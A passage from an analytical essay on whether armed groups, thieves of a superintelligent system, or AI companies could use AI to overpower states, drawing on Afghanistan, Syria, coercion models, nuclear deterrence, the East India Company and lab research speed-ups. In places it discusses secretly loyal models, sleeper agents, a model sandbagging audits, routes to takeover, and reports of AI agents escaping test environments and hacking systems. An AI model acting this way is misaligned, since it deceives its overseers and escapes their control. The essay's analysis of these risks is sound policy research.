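Even a falsifiable prediction may be hard to check. Investigators would have to find out what the attackers asked a model and whether the answers made a difference. If the attackers used a closed model, its developer may have a record of the conversations. If they ran an open-weight model on their own computers, the only record may be on machines they have destroyed. And if a group with its own chemists used AI for one step out of twenty, experts could reasonably disagree about whether to call the attack AI-enabled. The answer would depend on how likely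 the group was to complete that step without AI. The trial in Boston was meant to measure this for beginners, but nobody has measured it for terrorists.

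## Could an armed group use AI to defeat or coerce a state?

Armed groups sometimes defeat states without frontier AI. The Taliban took over Afghanistan in August 2021, and in December 2024 the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) led the offensive that overthrew Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. So Premise 4, that a capability gained through AI would be enough to overcome states, is not absurd for outside actors. Whether it holds depends on how much AI could provide of what these groups needed, and on whether the same methods could work against a stronger state.

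### Afghanistan in 2021 and Syria in 2024

On paper, the Afghan army and police were much stronger than the Taliban. Over two decades the United States spent nearly $90 billion on them and supplied 300 aircraft and more than 600,000 weapons, according to *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), an investigation by the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction. But the Afghan forces depended on American air support and maintenance. The US military carried out 7,423 airstrikes in 2019, then cut back sharply after the United States agreed in February 2020 to withdraw. The agreement also returned 5,000 prisoners to the Taliban, most of whom reportedly rejoined the war.

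The Afghan government had scattered its troops across small outposts. The Taliban cut the roads to these outposts, surrounded them and offered to spare soldiers who surrendered. The Taliban phoned one district police chief more than ten times before he surrendered. In Laghman province, elders negotiated for ten days over seven outposts, and at least 120 soldiers and police handed over their weapons and left safely. From 6 August 2021, the Taliban captured 33 of the country's 34 provinces in ten days. An Afghan squadron commander told SIGAR that he had brought 12 attack helicopters to defend Kabul, but that everyone who could fly an aircraft fled once the president left.

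The Syrian offensive was almost as fast. It began on 27 November 2024, and by 8 December the rebels had taken Aleppo, Hama, Homs and Damascus. The EU's asylum agency, EUAA, reports that soldiers abandoned their positions, and lists war fatigue, corruption, a neglected army and weakened allies among the causes. Russia had spent eight years rebuilding Assad's forces with little effect, according to Al Majalla's *Why Assad’s regime is collapsing so quickly* (2024). HTS's plans had been known since October, when Turkey tried to stop them, so the offensive is unlikely to have surprised the regime. Arab Center Washington DC's *Deciphering the Quick Collapse of the Assad Regime* explains that Turkey had also trained and funded the Syrian National Army, which fought alongside HTS.

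HTS did have one technical strength, a drone brigade called Al-Shaheen. Dass (2024), in *Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's Drone Force*, cites an estimate that it carried out as many as 20 strikes a day during the offensive, and thinks the drones helped HTS take a lot of ground quickly. He attributes this success to the territory HTS already held in north-western Syria, where it had spent years setting up workshops, bringing in parts and training pilots. McDonald (2024), in *The Drones of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham*, considers the drones less important than the group's professional organisation and the regime's weakness. This seems right, because the first rebels to enter Damascus came from the south, where government forces had already withdrawn from most of Dar'a province.

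| What the group needed | Taliban | HTS | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Rural districts across the country | Much of Idlib province | Very little |
| Fighters | Tens of thousands, plus released prisoners | Its own force and several allied ones | Better training and planning |
| Outside support | Refuge in Pakistan | Allies with Turkish backing | Very little |
| Weapons | Mostly light arms, some small drones | Home-made drones among others | Help with design and targeting |
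| Persuasion | Phone calls, elders, propaganda | Leaflets urging soldiers to defect | Many tailored or faked messages |
| A failing opponent | An army that had lost American support | A neglected army with distracted allies | A faster collapse, if one is already likely |

AI could probably have made the Taliban's phone calls, but the calls worked because armed men had surrounded the outpost and no American aircraft were coming. A soldier in a well-supplied base would have had little reason to listen.

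AI might still have made the most difference in persuasion. The Taliban spread a false story that the United States had secretly agreed to hand over certain districts. A former Afghan official told SIGAR that unpaid police left their posts after hearing such claims, and that soldiers then fled because they thought the police had made a deal. With current AI, a group could send each of many garrisons a convincing fake recording of its own commander ordering a retreat. This could bring down a shaky government sooner, and perhaps one that would otherwise have survived. An army is much less vulnerable if its soldiers trust their officers and can check an order.

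Mali may be the next test of whether armed groups can defeat or coerce a state. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, has joined forces with separatist rebels there, and ABC News' *What to know about the conflict in Mali* (2026) describes the result as the country's most serious security crisis in years. In September 2026, JNIM attacked a post on the edge of the capital, Bamako, and struck a drone base at Sévaré with explosive drones within 24 hours, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026). Reuters' *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics* (2026) describes similar methods elsewhere in Africa. Allen (2026) concludes in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* that accessible drones have given non-state groups an advantage, and that governments will need several layers of defence to counter it. Groups don't need a frontier model to gain this advantage, but AI may increase it by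 helping drones find targets when their radio link is jammed.

### Destroying, ruling and threatening

To take over a country, an armed group has to govern it as well as win battles. Arab News' *Al Qaeda-linked militants curb their brutality in seized Malian territory* (2026) reports that men from JNIM, an al-Qaeda-linked group, visit Poutchi, a Malian village by the Niger River, every few months. They tax crops and cattle, and later give food, medicine and animals to the poor. Five years ago they threatened to cut the throat of anyone who questioned their version of Islam. To govern the village, JNIM needs people who keep coming back and whom the villagers have some reason to obey. A virus or a power cut could do terrible harm there without giving anyone that control.

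A group that cannot rule might still force a government to do what it wants. For this to work, the government must believe that the group can and will carry out its threat. It must also believe that the harm will not happen if it obeys. Let p be the chance of an attack if the government refuses, q the chance if it gives in, H the harm from an attack and C the cost of giving in. Giving in makes sense only if

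(p − q) × H > C

Suppose an attack would do 1,000 units of harm and giving in would do 100. If giving in cuts the chance of an attack from 30 per cent to zero, it prevents 300 units of harm on average, so the government does better to give in. If the chance falls only to 25 per cent, giving in prevents 50 units on average, so the government does better to refuse. AI that made the attack ten times as harmful would raise that 50 to 500, so more destructive power can help a blackmailer. But if the government thinks an attack is equally likely either way, it gains nothing by giving in, however harmful the attack would be.

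A doomsday cult that wants everyone dead has no concession to ask for. A group with political aims does, but the government would have less reason to give in because the group would still have its virus and could make new demands. Giving in would also encourage others to try the same, which adds to C.

Ransomware gangs partly solve this problem by building a reputation for unlocking files after victims pay. This often persuades companies to pay, but it has worked less well against governments. In 2022 a gang called Conti disabled tax and customs systems in Costa Rica, demanded $10 million and then $20 million, and called for the government's overthrow. The president declared a national emergency, the government refused to pay, and Conti broke up within weeks. Costa Rica has no army, so its refusal did not depend on military strength.

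The group must also survive retaliation. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND points out that threats of punishment may not deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. He is writing about sabotage of AI projects, but the point applies equally to terrorists. A hidden group is hard to punish, but it can't collect taxes or hold a province. If it comes into the open to do so, the government can find it.

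### How often terrorism has worked

Abrahms (2006) examined how often terrorist groups achieve their policy aims. He studied the 28 groups on the US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations since 2001 and identified 42 aims from standard descriptions of them. By the time he wrote, the groups had achieved three of these aims, or 7 per cent. Counting limited successes raises the figure to 17 per cent. By comparison, the leading study of economic sanctions, which many experts consider a weak tool, found that they worked 34 per cent of the time.

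Hezbollah had two of the three successes. It drove international peacekeepers and Israeli troops out of southern Lebanon in 1984, and drove the Israelis out again in 2000. The third was the Tamil Tigers' control of parts of Sri Lanka from 1990, which the Sri Lankan army ended in 2009. All three successes were among the eight aims that concerned territory. Groups achieved none of the 22 aims that involved changing a country's political system or destroying its society.

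The choice of target mattered even more. Every group that succeeded attacked soldiers and officials more often than civilians. Abrahms explains this with a theory from psychology that people infer someone's purpose from the effects of their actions. If a group kills civilians, the public concludes that it wants to destroy their society, even if it has asked only for troops to leave a territory, and concessions then look pointless. On this theory, an AI-assisted attack that killed a million people would make a government less willing to bargain, because it would find it hard to believe that the attackers' aims were limited.

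Other scholars think terrorism works better than this. Robert Pape found that six of eleven suicide terrorism campaigns between 1980 and 2003 were followed by significant policy changes. Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter called terrorist groups "surprisingly successful in their aims". Abrahms replies that ten of Pape's eleven campaigns targeted just three countries, and that Pape counted partial Israeli withdrawals as victories while the number of settlers was rising.

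Abrahms's sample would also omit any group that had won and laid down its arms before 2001, so the true success rate over a longer period is probably higher. Groups strong enough to fight an army may both choose military targets and win more often, so their strength, rather than their choice of targets, may explain his finding about targets. Abrahms replies that anyone who blames the groups' weakness has already accepted that such groups rarely change government policy. That is a fair reply, but it leaves open whether AI could make them stronger.

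The Taliban and HTS each replaced a whole political system, which no group in the sample had done. They did so mainly by defeating or outlasting soldiers, so they did not have to persuade the old government of anything. Helping its fighters win is therefore a more promising use of AI for an armed group than killing civilians, but it requires the group to already have an army.

### Nuclear weapons as a limit

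Afghanistan, Syria and Mali have no nuclear weapons. In a chapter of the same RAND volume, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not let anyone dominate a country that has them. He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) broadly, for everything from current models to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities).

Fearon notes that nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which was normally necessary before 1945. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A conflict between nuclear powers is like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

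AI could undo this in two ways. The first would be to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons before it could fire them. An attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store at nearly the same moment, and it could never test the whole plan in advance. Suppose a country has 300 weapons in separate places and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is

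0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

and three weapons would survive on average. Even at 99.9 per cent each, there is about a one in four chance that at least one survives. The defender can also add decoys and move its weapons at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict. A cyberattack might disable the command system instead, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, and governments can disconnect these systems from outside networks more thoroughly.

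The second way would be a near-perfect defence. An opponent could try to evade it with missiles that change course unpredictably, or by smuggling a bomb into a city or sending one by underwater drone. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo partly because it worries about American missile defences.

Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail leaders and officers, though he considers such mind control fanciful. He also objects to arguments that assume AI can do anything physics permits, because no policy could protect anyone from such an AI. But his case is weaker if a leader would accept a real chance of losing a city, and he concedes that he can't rule out such leaders.

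The argument is about one state attacking another, and it applies differently to armed groups. Nuclear retaliation is little use against a group with no territory, so nuclear weapons do not protect a country from terrorism. They also can't protect a government from its own people. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991, and Pakistan has fought insurgents for years without being able to use its bombs against them. An armed group could in principle take over a nuclear-armed state from within, much as the Taliban took Kabul. But to dominate the world, the group would have to impose its will on all the other nuclear powers, and by then it would have a capital and an army that they could threaten to destroy.

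Fearon thinks the greater danger is that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical and perhaps radiological weapons. If AI let people everywhere make and release deadly, contagious germs, he considers it obvious that more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. He also expects AI to make propaganda more effective, leaving people unable to trust each other or act together, though he points out that social media already does this without much AI. Neither the weapons nor the propaganda would put the attackers in power.

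### Strategic monopoly and wonder weapons

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, take the possibility of domination much more seriously. They distinguish two levels of military advantage that AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its opponents in most conflicts while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. Their examples include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, electromagnetic weapons that burn out electronics, and advanced drones. A "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance, leaving every rival at one state's mercy. A state might achieve this by becoming able to locate submarines throughout the oceans or by building an effective missile shield.

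RAND's Jim Mitre described a similar danger to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asks what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the world's best programmers. Such a model might produce a "wonder weapon", for example one that finds and exploits flaws in an enemy's computers so well that it could deliver a "splendid first cyber strike".

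Fearon thinks wonder weapons are too unlikely to justify an intense arms race. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that superintelligence is more than a single weapon, because it would speed up all military research, including research into ways around each countermeasure. They compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. That conquest is also the best-known case of a small force defeating an empire, but the roughly 500 soldiers who landed in Mexico with Hernán Cortés in 1519 could not have done it alone, although their steel and gunpowder helped. Cortés took the Aztec capital two years later with tens of thousands of local allies, after smallpox had killed many of its defenders.

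All these advantages are meant for states, and most would be useless to a group without territory or industry. A missile shield needs radars, interceptors and factories. Watching the oceans takes sensors across millions of square kilometres. Even a brilliantly designed drone swarm requires factories, supply chains and training before anyone can use it in battle, as Fearon notes. HTS needed years to build a much simpler drone force.

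A cyberweapon is the main exception, because it is software that a group could steal, copy or have an AI model write. An armed group that could switch off a country's electricity, banks and phones for a month would have something close to subnuclear dominance in that one respect. If it also had an army nearby, it could attack while the government's troops could not communicate. Without an army, it could only cause chaos and make demands, and its threats would have the problems already discussed.

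The countries that armed groups are most likely to conquer may also have the least to lose from a cyberattack. Afghan soldiers surrendered because they had run out of water and ammunition, and a cyberattack would have added little. Rich countries depend much more on their networks, but they also have repair crews, reserves and allies, and the attackers would have no troops nearby to exploit the confusion.

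Any project large enough to build a strategic monopoly would also be a target. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance by hacking it or, if necessary, bombing its data centres. They call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that found a terrorist group's data centre could destroy it with far less risk of war than if it attacked another great power's.

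### If a small group obtained a superintelligence

The hardest case to dismiss is that a small group takes control of a superintelligent system, most likely by stealing it. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that such a system would give whoever controlled it a dominant advantage over everyone without one, and that the price of powerful AI will keep falling. But if superintelligence became cheap enough for a militia, most governments would already have it, and the militia would have no such advantage over them.

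Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out what superintelligence would have to do to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. It would have to bring a sudden leap in military capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and it would have to undermine nuclear deterrence. They expect that only well-resourced states with control over AI companies, data centres and chip factories could build the first such system. For a small group of thieves, the list of conditions is longer:

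1. The group gets a working copy before any major state has a comparable system, or finds a way to stop the original owner from using its own.
2. It finds enough computing power to run the system at a useful scale.
3. The system does what the group wants.
4. The system can turn its intelligence into physical power quickly, by building weapons, taking over existing ones or getting people to cooperate.
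5. It can disable or get round the nuclear forces of several countries.
6. No government notices in time to destroy the computers.
7. The group can keep control afterwards, over billions of people and over its own members.

One very capable system might meet several of these conditions at once, so it would be a mistake to give each a probability and multiply them, as John Mueller did for nuclear terrorism. Such a system could earn money or break into data centres to get more computing power, hide its activity, and recruit people who never learn whom they are working for. Someone who believes superintelligence could do all this will not find the second, fourth and sixth conditions very reassuring.

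The third condition becomes harder to meet as the system becomes more powerful. Katzke and Futerman point out that a decisive advantage requires a very rapid leap in capability, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of an AI system. Thieves would be less likely than the developer to keep control, because they would lack the developer's safety researchers and knowledge of how the system behaved in training. If the group lost control, the result might be catastrophic, but it would gain nothing.

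The first condition is the hardest to get around, because the group has to meet it before it has a superintelligence to help. After a successful theft, the developer would still have the same system and far more hardware to run it on. The group would therefore need its copy to do something irreversible within days or weeks, before the developer or its government used the original to stop it. Causing a pandemic might be possible in that time, but taking over the world's governments would be much harder. People inside the developer would find the first two conditions far easier to meet, since they would already have the model and the computers to run it.

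## Could an AI company gain a decisive advantage over governments?

AI developers are the non-state actors with the best chance of gaining a decisive advantage, because they already have the best models and the computers to run them. They often use a new model internally for months before they sell it, and their employees can often use versions with few safeguards. They also have the engineers who trained the models, large revenues, and customers in many governments, but they have no armies and no legal right to use force.

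A decisive strategic advantage requires world dominance, which a company would not necessarily gain by overpowering its own government. But a takeover of the United States would give the company's leader control of the American armed forces as well as the strongest AI. That might be an easier route to world power than fighting every government from outside, though other nuclear states could still retaliate.

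### AI-enabled coups

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how one person or a few people might use AI to seize a country, even an established democracy. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking, and can control robots. They note that many researchers and industry leaders thought in 2025 that such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

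Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse to cooperate. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some took only a few battalions, because the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, since their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be. AI that could replace people would weaken this protection by reducing the number whose cooperation a coup needs.

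An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader. Suppose an army buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which takes priority when the two conflict. The head of state may then be able to order an illegal act that human soldiers would have refused. A similar problem could arise in a company whose AI engineers follow every legal instruction. Building a hidden loyalty into the next model might be legal, in which case the AI engineers would do it if told to.

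An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its owner but works for someone else. A chief executive who had replaced most of the staff with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually to systems that the company helped to design for the army. Researchers have already trained experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. But Forethought describes the deception in current systems as basic and easy to discover. Building such deception into a prominent model would also take so much technical work that somebody would probably notice.

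The leader of an AI company could also gain power by keeping the best models from everyone else. Forethought estimates that if a human-level system used computing power as efficiently as the brain, an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of it by 2030, each working about five times as many hours as a person. The system may well not be that efficient, but even a thousandth as many copies would outnumber any government's planning staff.

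Openly loyal robots would mostly help heads of state and generals, because no army would knowingly buy machines that obey the supplier. A company's leader would have to build secret loyalties into the army's machines, hack them, or raise a private army. Hacking would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of the machines, since they might share the same flaws. But hacking could only produce a coup if the army had already automated much of its fighting force. A private army could work without that automation. In Forethought's scenario, the company builds factories and general-purpose robots for ordinary business, then uses them to make tiny drones when the government tries to break up the company. This is the least plausible route, because the company would need a huge industrial base and the government would have to leave it alone until it was too late to intervene.

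The company would also have to be well ahead of anyone who might check its work. An auditor with an equally good model might find the secret loyalty, and an army with such a model might repair the flaws before the company could exploit them.

### How a lead of months could grow

A developer whose AI can do research can use each model to build the next one sooner. *Demonstrating Restraint* mentions this as a reason a small lead might become much larger. In an invented example, two developers are three months apart, and each developer's research speed doubles every three months once its AI is good enough. The table shows progress in months of work at the original speed.

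| End of quarter | Leader's speed in the quarter | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 45 | 21 | 24 |

After a year, the leader is ahead by what would once have been two years of progress. But the follower still reaches every level exactly three months after the leader, because its own AI speeds up its research in the same way. To lengthen that delay, the leader has to do something more, such as buy up chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage them. Otherwise it has three months to turn its lead into an advantage its rivals can't undo, which is enough time to break into a lot of computers but very little time to build factories.

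Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much extra research work even a modest speed-up would take. Progress comes partly from growth in the computing power used for training (g_c) and partly from better methods that use it more efficiently (g_s). If AI doubles the total rate, g_c + g_s, while g_c stays the same, methods have to improve

(2(g_c + g_s) − g_c) ÷ g_s = 2 + g_c/g_s

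times as fast as before. That comes to 3 times if both used to contribute equally, and 2.5 times if methods used to contribute twice as much. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour (L) and computing power for experiments (C) matter equally, research speed is proportional to √(L × C). With C fixed, doubling the speed takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises this to about ten times because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Anthropic employees informally estimate that AI helps them by a similar factor, about 12.

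The same formula implies a limit on how fast a lead can compound. A hundredfold increase in labour would make research only ten times as fast unless the company also got more computers for experiments. A developer with highly capable AI researchers could still have to wait for chips and electricity.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from Anthropic, puts the February share at under 1 per cent. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and people still supervised the work.

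A share of the work is not the same as a gain in speed. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go only

1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35

times as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the real gain could be larger, but the estimate alone doesn't show that research has doubled in speed. A similar limit applies to programming. In a discussion of a model by Thomas Kwa of the nonprofit METR, which tests frontier models, one participant considers an engineer who spends half the time on other necessary work. If code is useless without that other work, even instant coding can't do more than double the engineer's output.

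To measure the overall speed-up at Anthropic, a small METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The team tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

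The estimate matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", defined as roughly a doubling in the pace of progress that AI could plausibly explain. Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. She notes that, on a naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year.

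*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by the blogger nostalgebraist, suggests that Anthropic's models may instead have sped up because the company benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025. If AI-assisted research had added to the earlier speedup, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it originally did, but each company seems to have doubled its pace only once. This is a serious objection, and METR's published evidence does not settle it, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

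Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. On 29 November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if the speed-up came after October, or if the lab now needs AI's help just to keep up its old pace.

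OpenAI measured the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same sample of its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, a related measure, is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between. If the loss uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 14 per cent a year after it (1 − e^−0.156).

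This need not mean that AI did the research. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power it had already built up. On this view, the sharp fall is a one-time catch-up and will not compound. Fixing pretraining probably explains a good part of the fall, since the timing fits.

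General capability indexes also show no comparable break. METR has suggested that the mismatch might arise because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that this is only a hypothesis. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore pull ahead without its loss figures showing it.

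AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic, by an uncertain amount, but this had not given the company a visible lead by October. Mantell and Stewart report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's general index that month, and that Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February.

### What could stop a company

Close rivalry between AI companies helps protect governments. If several companies have similar models, a government can use one company's AI to inspect another's, and can change suppliers if it loses trust in one. But this only works if the companies' unreleased models are also similar. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including Anthropic's internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Outsiders who compare only public models could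 therefore miss a growing lead.

A company also depends on things that states control. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and governments can block exports of both the chips and the machines. Governments can also cut off power to data centres, courts can freeze the company's accounts, and police can arrest its directors. A company that defied an order from Washington would have to gain a decisive advantage before anyone switched off its computers.

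But a government has to know that something is wrong. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement wasn't false, but it sounded much more reassuring than the private one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but concluded that they had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

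A company that meant to deceive could hide far more. Forethought warns that a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly in tests so that auditors underestimate it. Outsiders have few other ways to find out, since public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up work inside a company, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently become more open, though each chose what to disclose. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data that companies normally keep secret. OpenAI published its loss figures, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recognised that they would help competitors. He said that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

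Employees can refuse to help, or tell the public. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for software that analysed drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. But staff sometimes side with the chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned as chief executive within days. The more of the research AI does, the fewer people could notice a secret project or refuse to work on it. Developers still need hundreds of skilled people, which makes a secret loyalty much harder to arrange than in a fully automated company.

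Governments may also become so dependent on a company that they can't punish it. The Pentagon has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each, according to *Demonstrating Restraint*. These sums are small for both sides, but the dependence would grow if soldiers, spies and tax officials used the same company's models every day. Ukraine's trouble with Starlink shows how hard it is to replace such a supplier in wartime. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several independent companies, which would also make it harder for any one of them to plant a secret loyalty in the military's systems.

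All these protections depend on the government wanting to stop the company, but senior officials may be partners in the takeover or its leaders. Forethought lists heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. A president could put the country's AI development under a single agency, reserve the best models for a few allies, and use them to win elections, watch opponents and find legal ways around the courts. The company might supply the models willingly or under orders. The government's control over chips, electricity and police would then help the plotters. On present evidence, a company that acted alone against its own government would probably fail, while an alliance between a company's leaders and a head of state has a much better chance. A takeover by such an alliance would not fit the original claim well, because part of the state would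 be on the winning side.

### The East India Company

A private company has conquered states before. Queen Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. For about 150 years it was mainly a trading firm with a few fortified settlements on the Indian coast. In 1757, at Plassey, Robert Clive led about 3,000 of its troops against the ruler of Bengal, who had perhaps 50,000. Clive had secretly promised the throne to Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, who kept much of the army out of the battle. Local bankers also backed the plot.

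In 1765, after another victory, the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect taxes from tens of millions of people in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. By the early nineteenth century, the company had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. Its infantry and artillery were well drilled, but Indian rulers soon hired European officers to train their own troops in the same way. The company stayed ahead more because of its tax revenue, its access to credit, the Royal Navy's help and divisions among its opponents.

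The East India Company never came close to ruling Britain. It ran short of money in 1772 and had to ask the government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year and passed a law to regulate how it governed its territories. A law of 1784 set up a government board to supervise its rule in India. Parliament ended most of the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trading business in 1833. After a large uprising in India in 1857, the Crown took over the company's territories and army. The company closed in 1874.

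Britain could do this because the company relied on the British government for its charter, loans and naval support. But Parliament took 16 years after Plassey to pass its first serious law on the company's rule, and 101 years to take over completely. Many members of Parliament owned company shares, and from 1767 the company paid the government £400,000 a year. In the meantime, a famine killed at least a million people in Bengal while the company kept collecting taxes.

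Bengal's ruler had no such hold over the company. An AI developer might likewise gain far more power over a weak foreign government than over its own, especially if its own government approved. The British takeover did not free the people the company had conquered, since Britain ruled India until 1947. Other countries may similarly doubt that it matters whether a company or its government leads in AI. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman skill at the board game Go, as a sign of American state power, according to research quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint*. A rival state that thinks this way may try to sabotage a leading company long before the company could threaten anyone.

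The comparison is weakest on speed. The East India Company took decades to turn its early victories into an empire, so Parliament did not need to act quickly. If AI research began to compound, a government that took 16 years to respond would be far too late.

### Recent acts of state power

The US government has relied partly on voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

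A company can break a voluntary promise without breaking the law, but the government also has stronger tools. The June export restriction on Claude Fable 5 did not need Anthropic's consent. But it stopped people from using a product, which is different from stopping the developer from using the model in its own research. Auditors who can see internal models would be more useful against a secret lead, and the accord could provide them if the companies let them see enough. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff.

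The European Union has clearer legal powers than the United States over what AI companies sell. The Next Web reports that since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion. That should deter ordinary carelessness, but it would hardly deter someone who expected to take over a government. Restricting sales would hurt the company more, though European customers would also lose the model. Neither penalty lets the Commission seize a data centre in Texas, whereas the United States has that kind of physical power over most of the leading developers.

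The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reports that it plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, because both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers this kind of model testing. If they are right, the exemption could also cover part of the period when only the developer has access to a new model, which is when its lead is greatest.

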